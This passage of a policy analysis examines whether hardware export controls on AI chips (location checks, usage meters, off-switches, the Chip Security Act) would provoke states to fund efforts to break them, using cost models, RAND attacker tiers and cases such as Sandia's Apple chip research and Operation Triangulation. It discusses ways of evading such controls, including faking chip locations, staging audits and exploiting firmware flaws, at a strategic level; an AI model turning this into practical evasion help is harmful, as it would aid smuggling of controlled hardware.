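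Avellar, AI Frontiers and Ansari do not try to measure this, and CSET's simulation compares detection methods. The closest evidence concerns China's efforts to replace American chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. This suggests that a state's effort depends partly on how tightly others restrict it, contrary to the simplest version of the claim that controls only change the price of evasion.

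Experience with a looser policy points the other way. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the American decision to sell China H200 chips, which are less advanced than Nvidia's best, did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI technology. That fits the view that China had already committed itself and would not respond much to small changes in American policy. But neither the model nor this case is about breaking chip controls, and a state could keep its industrial plans steady while redirecting its intelligence services.

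A state could also respond to a control by getting access to chips another way. Tang and Tran describe remote access to chips in foreign data centres as the path of least resistance. A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them or break the controls inside them. While renting remains possible, a location check may mostly push companies towards it, and a state would have little reason to concentrate its efforts on breaking the check. The November 2026 rule on remote access was meant to restrict such renting. If it works, smuggled chips will become more valuable, and so will any means of defeating their controls.

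## What a state would gain by breaking each kind of control

A state has reason to assign its best hardware specialists to defeating a chip control only if the gain is worth their time. That gain varies greatly between controls, because a chip keeps working after it fails a location check but stops when it loses its authorisation.

| Control | What happens to a smuggled chip if nobody breaks the control | What a break adds |
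|---|---|---|
| Location check | It computes normally, but the regulator may notice that it has gone missing | Concealment |
| Meter that only reports | It computes normally, but its readings stop or look suspicious | A false record of its work |
| Meter tied to a licence | It runs until its allowance runs out | Unlimited use |
| Off-switch | It stops when its authorisation expires | The chip's computing power |

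### Location checks

Breaking a location check is useful to a state while the break can still hide the shell company that bought the smuggled chips, its suppliers and the next shipment. It is worth very little once the chips are running in a Chinese data centre and the shell company has disappeared. An attacker therefore needs the break before the chips leave the place where they are supposed to be.

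Concealment could still be worth a lot in total. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. In the earlier invented example about the cost of evasion, a location check raised a smuggler's expected loss by $5,000 per chip. A break that removed that added loss from all 140,000 chips would save $700 million a year.

But nobody would pay $700 million for a break if they could pass the check for less. IAPS estimated that a private link across a border would cost between $39 and $585 per chip per year if 2,400 chips shared it. At those rates, links for 140,000 chips would cost roughly $5 million to $82 million a year. Links would not work on every route, since even a perfect connection cannot make a chip in Beijing answer as fast as one in Brazil. Where they do work, they limit what a laboratory's break is worth.

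### Off-switches

If all the chips in the 2024 estimate had carried a working off-switch, a reusable way to defeat it would have been worth up to $5–7 billion in that year alone. That is several times the hypothetical $1 billion budget for a secret non-state project in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. A government that expected AI to decide a military contest might value the chips well above their market price.

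The figure is an upper limit because few people would smuggle chips that they expected to stop working. A reseller could not afford to stockpile them in the hope that somebody would find a way to break the off-switch, but a government could, and it could also pay for the search. An off-switch might therefore drive out private smugglers and leave the state as the main remaining buyer, the case in which the claim that controls provoke state efforts is most plausible.

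A country could also gain from breaking the off-switches on chips it had bought legally. Suppose the United States let Chinese companies buy advanced chips on condition that the chips had an off-switch. The chips would work from the first day, so breaking the off-switch would add no computing power while the United States kept renewing their authorisations. It would let China keep using the chips if the renewals stopped.

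The amount of hardware at stake could then be much larger than the amount smuggled. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion last quarter from selling less advanced chips in China. At that rate, legal sales would come to $9.6 billion a year, more than the smuggling estimate for 2024. A government insuring itself this way would want to keep the break secret until a crisis, since using it sooner would give the chipmaker time to repair the flaw. Other countries that depended on the same chips, including friendly ones, might want the same insurance.

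### Meters

Breaking a meter that only reports usage lets the owner understate how much computing a chip has done. Suppose a developer runs 2,400 chips for a year and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. To appear below that level, the developer would have to make the meters miss two-thirds of the work.

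Falsifying the meters that record chip use would not make the resulting model more capable. A company would gain only freedom from the duties that come with crossing the compute threshold. A state that had promised in a treaty to limit its training runs could use the same false record to hide a project, which might be worth far more.

In both cases, leaving two-thirds of the chips out of the report would be easier than breaking the meter. A broken meter is valuable mainly when the regulator already knows how many chips the owner has, so a good registry or location check would make meters more attractive to attack. This matters little to smugglers, because regulators don't expect readings from chips that are officially missing.

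If the meter also counts down a licensed allowance, as in the offline licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, an owner who stops the count can use the chip without limit. Similarly, if a location check is combined with region locking, an owner who defeats the check can use the chip outside its permitted region. An attacker's gain depends more on the penalty attached to a measurement than on what the control measures.

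### Looser sales in return for controls

CAIS Action Fund argues that location verification would let American companies sell more chips to trusted partners abroad while still cutting off smugglers. Without it, the group says, the United States must either restrict exports broadly, which encourages other countries to invest in Chinese technology, or accept widespread smuggling.

This bargain would increase the value of breaking even a simple location check. Suppose the United States lets 10,000 chips a year into a country with a smuggling problem, and a rival diverts 1,000 of them. Because officials trust a new location check, they raise the limit to 50,000. If the rival has secretly broken the check and diverts the same share, it gets 5,000 chips. At $37,500 each, the extra 4,000 are worth $150 million a year. The break makes all the chips appear to be in place, so the sales continue. The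 rival would have to be careful, since discovery could end the larger supply.

Looser controls on sales to the rival itself could reduce its need to hide smuggled chips. Transformer expected in 2025 that relaxing controls on certain Nvidia chips would reduce demand for smuggled ones. But another bill in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. If both bills pass, any relaxation in return for location checks would mostly benefit third countries, where smugglers already obtain many of their chips.

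### The Chip Security Act

On 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and negotiators were still working on the annual defence bill that is supposed to include it. Faisal reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other export bills. Faisal also reported that the defence bill's text could appear within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had not previously signalled support for the three measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass them by the end of the year. The final wording may differ from the versions published so far.

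Those versions have changed considerably. The original Senate bill would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it had advanced the House bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. The March version allowed a year instead of 180 days and offered several ways to comply.

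In June, the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a similar text to the House defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware. The definition lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the commerce secretary considers reliable;
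- location verification by signal timing, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism or combination that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The attestation route requires an American company to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This requirement would suit an American cloud provider running its own data centre abroad better than a local distributor. Neither an audit nor an attestation requires any mechanism inside the chip, so a semiconductor laboratory would have nothing to break.

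Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it may be read as directing the secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund overstates this when it says, of an earlier version with the same phrase, that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause prevents officials from reading the act as an instruction to require kill switches, but it does not clearly forbid the secretary from requiring them under other powers.

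For now, a state that defeated the act's mechanisms would gain concealment. Rohlf's argument about the reward for breaking controls concerned those that restrict use, so it applies much less to this bill. Breaking a location check could become more valuable later, because the June text requires the secretary to recommend changes that would allow "more flexibility" over where companies may send chips that carry the mechanisms.

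Even concealment matters less if nobody has to report a failed check, because a smuggler then has little need to fake a missing chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims legal expertise, quotes the Act's March version. That version required a rule for reporting to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including cases with evidence of tampering. The June text says only that the rule "may include" such reporting.

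### Several weak targets or one

Having several possible mechanisms helps smugglers if they can route their chips to the weakest one. Rehman reads the March version as requiring only one of the options, which the Commerce Department would choose. The June text lets the department vary the requirement by region and by company. A smuggler could set up a shell company wherever the department required less, but could not simply choose an audit over a signal-timing check.

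Audits can be easy to cheat. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which defendants allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Rehman objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

The companies doing the checking may also have mixed motives. CAIS Action Fund says that under the act, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require only ten more government employees, at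 a cost of $12 million up to 2031. It lists their expected tasks as writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, and does not mention inspecting data centres.

A state laboratory could gain more from a flaw in the firmware that answers location checks than from fooling an audit. A warehouse of dummy servers might deceive one audit, but the next site would need its own dummies and accomplices. A firmware flaw could work on every chip that runs that firmware. The act would therefore give smugglers several weak targets, but give a state only one that might justify a concentrated effort. That target is less attractive while the weak options remain open, because the state can send chips through places where officials rely on audits.

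The fourth option allows a government to require both audits and signal timing for the same chips, which could close the easy routes. A smuggler would then have to both stage a convincing data centre and fake the chips' replies. Combining the checks would make the control better, but it would also make a reusable way to defeat the signal-timing check more valuable.

A state would also gain less from breaking a chip's control mechanism if it could get chips that lack one. The June text is not to be read as directing the secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. A buyer there could obtain chips without the mechanism and smuggle them out. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies can already sell AI chips to the American affiliate of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker, without a licence, because current rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms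 in the United States.

The market may leave states with a single control to break, whatever Congress does. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, now compulsory for cloud operators outside the United States, can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. If the Commerce Department accepted it as a way to comply, one company's tool could become the standard check on a large share of the advanced chips abroad. The software would be a target even if the act failed, so an attack on it would be weak evidence that the mandate had provoked the attack.

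### The deadline and the tampering study

The act's one-year deadline determines which kind of mechanism an attacker would face first. Both the March and June versions call for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The June text adds that the secretary need not require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware. James Petrie, a compute security specialist, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key needed for location checks is already built into its processors. A rival that has those chips can begin studying them before the requirement takes effect.

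Under the June text, the secretary would have to report within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years, on how vulnerable the mechanisms are to tampering and whether they introduce new weaknesses. The report must also estimate what it would cost to defeat them "at-scale". That estimate is close to the figure that supporters of the price claim need, because it would have to distinguish attacks that work on a few chips from those that work on thousands.

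If the act became law in December 2026, the mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the first cost estimate by December 2028. Improved mechanisms might not be required until about the end of 2030, as Rehman calculates from the March version's similar schedule. The department would have some guidance in choosing mechanisms, because an earlier report, due within 210 days, must recommend ones that would detect smuggling effectively and must identify research that could make them more robust. But that report would not have to estimate the cost of an attack.

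The June text does not address what a successful attack would be worth to a rival, and the cost estimate will be hard to interpret without that. A $100 million attack would make no sense for a smuggler trying to hide one shipment of 2,400 chips worth about $90 million in total, but it would be cheap for a government with several billion dollars' worth of chips that had stopped working.

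## How much states already invest in breaking hardware

People who disagree about chip controls can agree that large states already attack hardware. The price claim depends on those states having an existing capability that they can redirect at a new target with little extra money or staff. The provocation claim depends on a mandate moving AI chips up a state's list of targets, so that attacking them gets more people and money than attacking an ordinary target would.

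*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives figures that help separate the two. The study examines how attackers might steal the trained parameters of an advanced AI model, and draws on interviews with 32 experts, six of them government information security specialists.

### Ordinary and top-priority operations

RAND sorts operations into five levels of capability. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

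| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| Cybercrime syndicates | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The last step, from a standard operation to a top-priority one, brings ten times as many people and up to 100 times the money. A top-priority operation that lasts three years uses 3,000 person-years, compared with 100 for a standard one. RAND also assumes that the top-priority operation's staff have expertise years ahead of anything public.

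The most capable countries can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A single top-priority operation can cost $1 billion, as much as a year of 100 standard operations at their maximum budgets. No government would start one without a high-level decision.

These levels are definitions, which RAND describes as thresholds along a continuum. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them unchanged. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about the capabilities of states than about those of weaker attackers. Many of those with a national security background said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record probably understates what states can do.

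RAND comes close to stating the price claim when it warns against judging a state's attack by the cost of developing it from nothing. States maintain tools and teams that they use many times, so one more attack costs much less than the first. RAND also thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the skill to get through hardware protections.

States spend heavily on cyber operations, but the public figures do not show how much goes to breaking hardware. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. For China, RAND cites only a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that the country has more than 175,000 hackers. A $10 million operation would use about 0.3% of the $3.7 billion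 US allocation, and a $1 billion operation spread over four years would use nearly 7% of that amount each year.

### What a higher priority would buy

RAND's experts also estimated how likely each kind of attack is to succeed. They gave a standard state operation a 20–40% chance of getting through physical hardware protection, and a top-priority one a 40–60% chance. They gave attackers at the three lower levels at most a 20% chance.

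At the midpoints, moving from a standard operation to a top-priority one raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, for up to $990 million more. If a break is worth V to the state, the step pays when

0.2 × V > $990 million

or when V is above roughly $5 billion. A working off-switch on every chip smuggled to China in 2024 would have made a break worth at most $5–7 billion that year, so it might just justify the step. Defeating a location check is worth far less, because smugglers could probably fake many locations for tens of millions of dollars a year. It could justify a standard operation but not a national project.

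A state could also try again. If two standard operations each had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 51% of the time, and together they would cost one-fiftieth as much as a top-priority operation. The attempts would not really be independent, since a second team of similar ability might fail for the same reasons as the first. Even so, a cost-conscious government would probably begin with a standard operation and raise the priority only if that failed.

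RAND's estimates don't fit chip controls exactly. They are for a thief who has to reach someone else's equipment and may decide the risk is too high. A state that owns the chips has neither problem, so it should do better at both levels.

RAND gave a standard state operation a better than 80% chance of finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and a 60–80% chance of getting what it needed by bribing or persuading an insider. Both estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with only common security measures, and a chipmaker should be a harder target. Still, the estimates suggest that such an operation could defeat a control written in firmware. If so, a concentrated national effort would make sense mainly against controls that rely on well-protected hardware.

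### American research on commercial chips

The most detailed public evidence of a standing programme comes from the United States. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, gave The Intercept (2015) classified documents about a secret annual conference sponsored by the CIA and hosted by the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. NSA staff took part, and researchers from the US government-funded Sandia National Laboratories presented work on defeating the security of Apple's chips. The first conference took place in 2006, the year before Apple released the iPhone.

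Apple's chips contained two secret keys, one unique to each device and one shared by every device with the same model of processor. The researchers went after the shared key. Two presentations in 2011 covered how to extract it, one by physical means and one without damaging the chip. Success with the A4 processor would have let the agencies decrypt the startup firmware of the iPhone 4, the iPod touch and the original iPad, and search it for flaws that worked on all three. A year later, Sandia presented on the next processor, the A5.

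The documents do not show whether the work on Apple's keys succeeded, but researchers at the 2010 conference claimed they could extract the keys used by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. BitLocker works with a separate security chip that stores the keys and guards against unauthorised changes to software, a job similar to that of a root of trust in an AI chip.

Such a programme can spread its effort thinly. According to a leaked budget, one project, called Analysis of Target Systems, received $35 million in 2012 and had more than 200 staff. It was to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. An even split would give each product $700,000 and about four people, well below the limits of RAND's standard operation. The real split was surely uneven, and the budget does not show how many of the products were chips.

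A team like this would treat a new chip control as one more product on the list, much as the price claim predicts. But by the same figures, the budget for attacking a target could grow more than a thousandfold if the target moved from an average place on that list to RAND's top level.

Money and staff did not guarantee a ready supply of breaks either. According to the summary of one of the 2011 presentations, the intelligence agencies depended on "a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, and Apple eventually fixed them.

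Sometimes agencies avoided the hardware. The Intercept reports that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the networks of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, and stole encryption keys in bulk. RAND mentions an older case in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and gained access to dozens of countries' secrets. A state facing an off-switch might likewise try to steal the private key that signs the licences. This would require spies and hackers more than a semiconductor laboratory, and good protection inside the chip would not prevent it.

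All of this evidence concerns the United States, and the documents about Apple are more than a decade old. Most supporters of chip controls have China in mind as the rival, but no comparable Chinese budget has leaked. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that if American researchers could find these flaws, Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers quite likely could too. That is a reasonable guess.

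### The hidden feature in the iPhone

Operation Triangulation, an iPhone hacking campaign that bypassed Apple's hardware memory protections, is more recent evidence. Kaspersky (2023), the Russian security company that discovered the campaign, traced the bypass to a chip feature that Apple had never publicly documented. It thinks Apple may have intended the feature for testing or debugging. Kaspersky's researchers needed extensive reverse engineering to understand what the attackers had done.

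It is unclear how the attackers learned of the feature. They could have studied the chip closely, stolen design documents or had help from someone who knew the design. Any of these would suggest a patient, well-funded organisation, and the campaign ran for about four years. Schneier on Security called it "nation-state stuff".

Nobody has established which state carried out the attack. Russian officials blamed the NSA, but BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* notes they offered no evidence. Kaspersky's Boris Larin said the company could not conclusively attribute the attack to any known group.

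In March 2026, Google and the security company iVerify described a set of iPhone hacking tools named Coruna. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that the toolkit includes an updated version of code from Operation Triangulation, and concludes that both probably come from the same framework. According to TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna*, two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its Trenchant division had developed at least part of Coruna. If they are right, Operation Triangulation may have used tools from a Western contractor. That would still not identify the government that ordered the attack, and Coruna later reached other attackers, including criminals.

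The attack shows that somebody did demanding hardware work on a consumer chip when no export control was at stake. This supports the price claim's account of existing capability. But the attackers wanted the secrets on people's phones, and a smuggled AI chip holds no such secrets. A state therefore has less reason to use the same skills on AI chips before a mandate, and the case does not settle whether a mandate would redirect those skills to AI chips.

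Apple's response also matters for Rohlf's worry about repairs. Apple could not change the hardware in phones it had already sold, but a software update stopped attackers from using the feature. A chipmaker can therefore sometimes block attacks on a hardware weakness without changing the circuits, if the owner installs the update.

### China's flaw-reporting rule

In 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, China had already begun to pool knowledge of security flaws, which is part of what breakable chip controls are predicted to provoke. According to the Atlantic Council, a Chinese provider of network products that reports a flaw to the appropriate vendor must also notify the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within a few days.

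At that point the vendor has often not yet fixed the flaw. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* quotes researchers who found that the rule gives the government access to flaws that earlier rules had missed, and that the information then reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for the US Congress, says the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government and often uses contractors for its operations. The commission also says China's rules cover flaws in both hardware and software.

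China also collects flaws through hacking contests and a national database. In 2018 it stopped sending researchers to Pwn2Own, a foreign contest that pays hackers for finding flaws and passes the results to manufacturers. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in the same year Beijing said flaws found at Chinese contests must go to the government. Intrinsec's *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024) reports that people who submit flaws to the national database must include code that demonstrates them, and that the operators promise larger rewards for better information.

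It is harder to establish how much of this material the intelligence services use. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* found that Chinese institutions were disclosing fewer flaws to vendors and the public, even though more institutions were taking part, and infers that the state is keeping a larger share for its own use. Intrinsec draws a similar conclusion after finding that submissions to one national database had fallen and that another was obscuring its data. This is plausible, but the count of public reports would also fall if researchers were sending their reports to a different office or avoiding the system.

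The rule weakens one part of the provocation claim, because China evidently did not need a chip control to start pooling flaws. It does not weaken another part, because companies report flaws to the state, and none of these accounts describes the state passing flaws back to companies so that they can use restricted products more freely. The intelligence ministry's contractors may receive some, but for espionage. A government that wanted to distribute a break to its AI companies would have to set up a channel for it.

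The rule may also miss the people most likely to break a chip control. As the Atlantic Council describes it, the deadline starts when a company tells the vendor about a flaw. A data centre operator that has broken the controls on its smuggled chips has no reason to tell Nvidia. The commission describes a wider duty, covering all flaws that companies and researchers discover, but to comply, a company would have to admit to holding smuggled chips. The government might learn more by asking its leading AI companies directly.

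China can also call on people outside government. The commission wrote in 2022 that the armed forces' Strategic Support Force could mobilise civilian data centres and militias of technically skilled people from telecoms companies, security firms and universities. Such a mobilisation would be close to the concentrated effort that the provocation claim predicts, and the arrangements for it existed before any mandate. Whether China would use them for AI chips depends, again, on its priorities.

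### How well the skills transfer to AI chips

Some of a hardware team's tools and skills apply to almost any chip. Laboratory instruments, methods for reading firmware and experience with keys stored in silicon are as useful on an AI chip as on a phone. AI chips also share security features with other devices, including signed firmware and a root of trust, so a team that has attacked these elsewhere would already have relevant experience.

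Knowledge of a particular design transfers much less well. Sandia's researchers worked on the A5 after the A4 even though Apple had designed both, and Apple created a new shared key for each processor. An AI chip is much larger than a phone's processor and runs in a cluster with fast connections and heavy cooling. A team moving from phones would need time to learn where the control is and which parts of the chip it depends on. A country that designs its own AI chips could shorten this time by bringing in engineers from industry, though this would delay their other work.

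AI chips may be easier to break than phones. RAND considered graphics processors, the family to which most AI chips belong, "relatively nascent" and therefore more vulnerable. It noted that researchers kept reporting serious flaws in the software that operates these chips, and that no public programme paid people to find them. In January 2024, for example, researchers disclosed a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a processor's memory. Phone makers have had years of attacks to learn from, while owners of AI chips have mostly wanted them to be secure and had little reason to attack them.

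If today's AI chips are weak, a state's standing team could probably defeat an early control with little extra effort, so a mandate could fail without provoking a concentrated effort. If chipmakers spent several years hardening the chips, as CNAS proposes, that team might fail, and the state would then have to decide whether to escalate. Better security therefore makes a break less likely, but it also makes it more likely that any break that does happen came from a concentrated effort.

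RAND wrote this in 2024, and its evidence concerns general security, not chip controls. No public test has measured how long a team experienced with phones or smartcards would take to defeat a control on a current AI chip.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper proofs

RAND's levels are based on the assumption that finding flaws takes many skilled people, which no longer holds for much software. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council gave the traditional view on the Lawfare podcast, saying that the search for flaws is highly manual and that China's larger workforce should worry policymakers. China was already trying to rely less on that labour. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed Chinese contests to automate finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.

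AI systems can now do much of this work. Suppose one could search a chip control's firmware for flaws at a cost of $200, a fifth of the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. Unlike an intruder in a company's network, an attacker with a smuggled chip in their own laboratory would also have no defender watching. But searching the firmware would not get the attacker past protections in the silicon.

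If such searches become routine, a smuggling network or a mid-sized AI company could look for a break in firmware controls without state help, and a national effort may be unnecessary. The provocation claim would then be much weaker for these controls. That would do little to help the claim's critics, however, because a search costing a few hundred dollars would add almost nothing to the price of a $37,500 chip.

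The same abilities could help defenders. Engineers can write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain security property, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts a lot of time, so designers have reserved them for small, critical programs. AI that wrote them quickly would let chipmakers use them much more widely.

Mathematical proof should suit a chip control, because the control's software can be small. Designers could prove that the firmware never accepts an invalid licence, or that no outside message can make it reveal its key. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends a similar combination of minimal features and mathematical proof to protect AI models from the most capable states. Its design also relies on restricting physical access to the building, which is impossible when the attacker owns it.

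A proof covers only the properties its writers state, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as described. Such a description could omit something like the hidden feature in the iPhone. An attacker can also violate the proof's assumptions by physically disturbing the chip. Proofs could therefore remove many of the flaws that AI makes easy to find, leaving physical attacks as the main way to defeat the controls. Those attacks still require instruments, sample chips and experienced staff, so state laboratories would keep their advantage in carrying them out.

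Timing favours the attacker. Before shipping a chip, its maker can search the source code for flaws with the best available AI models, and it has better information than any outsider. But if the chip's owner then refuses updates, the firmware stays the same for years while the models used to attack it improve. Later models may therefore break a control that withstood the ones available when the chip shipped. A sound proof that the control is secure would still hold against later models, as long as its assumptions held.

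## How the cost of one break spreads over many chips

A laboratory that sets out to defeat a chip control pays much of the bill before it has unlocked a single chip. Whether the work pays off depends on how many chips it can then unlock and how much extra effort each one takes. The cost of evasion per chip is

F / N + c

where F is the fixed cost of finding the break, N is the number of chips the attacker uses it on, and c is the cost of applying it to each one.

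Suppose a break costs $100 million to find and almost nothing to apply. A smuggler with one shipment of 2,400 chips would pay about $41,700 per chip, more than the $37,500 each chip is worth. A state with 450,000 chips would pay about $222 per chip. If the break also required $20,000 of laboratory work on every chip, the state would pay about $20,222 per chip, and acquiring more chips would hardly lower that figure.

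Smartcard testers already score the first break separately from repeats. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses "identification" for the effort of creating an attack and showing that it works, and "exploitation" for the effort of repeating it on another card using the first attacker's instructions. Testers award points for each, and more points mean a harder attack. More than a month of work earns five points if it is needed for identification but eight if it is needed for exploitation, so a card gets more credit for slowing down every repeat than for slowing down the discovery. If the first attacker finds a master key that all the cards share, exploitation earns no points.

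Lennert Wouters, a hardware security researcher, uses the label "Break Once Run Everywhere" for attacks that cost little to repeat. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes a similar distinction between attacks on internet users. Some cost about the same however many people they reach, while others take effort for each victim and are only worthwhile against unusually valuable ones. The need for separate effort protects most internet users, who have little worth stealing. It protects AI chips less well, because chips of the same model are worth roughly the same, so if unlocking one is worthwhile for a state, unlocking the rest probably is too.

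### How much a state would spend

A simple model shows when a state would pay for the search. It is only an illustration, and its figures are assumptions. The state commits a budget E to finding a reusable break, and its chance of success is

1 − exp(−E / D)

where D measures how difficult the control is to break. A state that spends exactly D succeeds 63% of the time, and one that spends twice as much succeeds 86% of the time. More money always helps, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

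If the state succeeds, it gains

B = N × v

where v is the value of unlocking one chip. This is usually less than the chip's price. It is what the state gains compared with its next-best way of getting the same computing power, such as renting chips abroad or using Chinese ones, minus the per-chip cost c.

The state should keep adding to the budget until another dollar raises its expected gain by only a dollar. That happens at

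E = D × ln(B / D)

if B is greater than D. If B is smaller, even the first dollar loses money and the state should spend nothing. With the best budget, the chance of success is 1 − D/B.

Suppose a state has 450,000 chips with an off-switch, which is a little more than three years of smuggling at the rate estimated for 2024. If unlocking each chip is worth $10,000, B is $4.5 billion. If D is $500 million, the state should spend about $1.1 billion, or $2,440 per chip, and would succeed about 89% of the time. That spending is slightly above the top budget on RAND's scale, so with these numbers the model predicts the kind of national effort that the provocation claim describes.

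If the same chips were divided equally among ten companies that do not cooperate, each would gain $450 million from a break. That is less than D, so none of them would spend anything on the search, although together they would gain as much as the state. A government can therefore make the search worthwhile just by pooling the companies' interests, even if it values the chips no more than they do.

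This result depends on the chips being split equally among the companies. A company with a fifth of the chips would have $900 million to gain and should spend about $294 million on its own, with a 44% chance of success. A commercial hacking firm could also sell one break to all ten companies, but its first customers might pass the break on for free or refuse to let their competitors have it. ENISA notes that rival criminal organisations might not share an attack they are using for profit. A government avoids these problems if it pays for the search itself and decides who gets the break.

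If v falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the state has only $450 million to gain, and it also spends nothing. The value could fall that far if companies could rent chips cheaply, if Chinese chips improved, or if the control only reported a location that smugglers could easily fake by other means.

However, a location check may also be much easier to break than an off-switch. If D were only $10 million, the state should spend about $38 million even with v at $1,000, and it would almost certainly succeed. That would pay for about four of RAND's standard state operations, which is well short of a national effort.

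### Why better security can attract more effort

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, analysed an equivalent model, adapted from one that dates to RAND's work on weapons deployment around 1951. In their version, the attacker makes a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. They found that the attacker should never spend more than about 37% of the prize, and that as a defence improves, the attacker spends more, then less, and finally nothing. They call the defender's cost of reducing the attacker's spending to nothing the "price of deterrence".

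With a prize of $4.5 billion, the pattern looks like this:

| Difficulty (D) | State's best budget | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $380 million | 98% |
| $500 million | $1.1 billion | 89% |
| $1.66 billion | $1.66 billion | 63% |
| $3 billion | $1.2 billion | 33% |
| $4.5 billion or more | Nothing | 0% |

The claim that breakable controls provoke concentrated state efforts is therefore most plausible for controls of medium strength. A weak control takes only a modest effort to break, and a very strong one isn't worth attacking. But the table shows that the chance of success keeps falling as controls get stronger, so a government that hardens a control may provoke a larger attack and still be better off, unless the attack does harm in some other way.

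The model is more reliable about whether a state would try than about how much it would spend. The table assumes that the state commits its whole budget at the start, perhaps because it is in a hurry and needs many teams working at once. A patient state could pay as it went and stop as soon as it succeeded. In the main example, it would spend $500 million on average and would eventually succeed if it never gave up. In both cases, the state starts only if B is greater than D.

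The curve also appears to have the wrong shape when compared with RAND's expert estimates. The midpoints of those estimates are a 30% chance of getting through hardware protection with $10 million and only a 50% chance with $1 billion. No single value of D fits both. The first estimate implies a D of about $28 million, at which a $1 billion budget would be nearly certain to succeed. This is probably because targets vary, from those the first competent team can break to those that are secure against almost any budget. With a prize of $4.5 billion, RAND's midpoints give the $10 million operation a slightly higher expected profit than the $1 billion one, whereas the optimal budget in the model is more than $1 billion.

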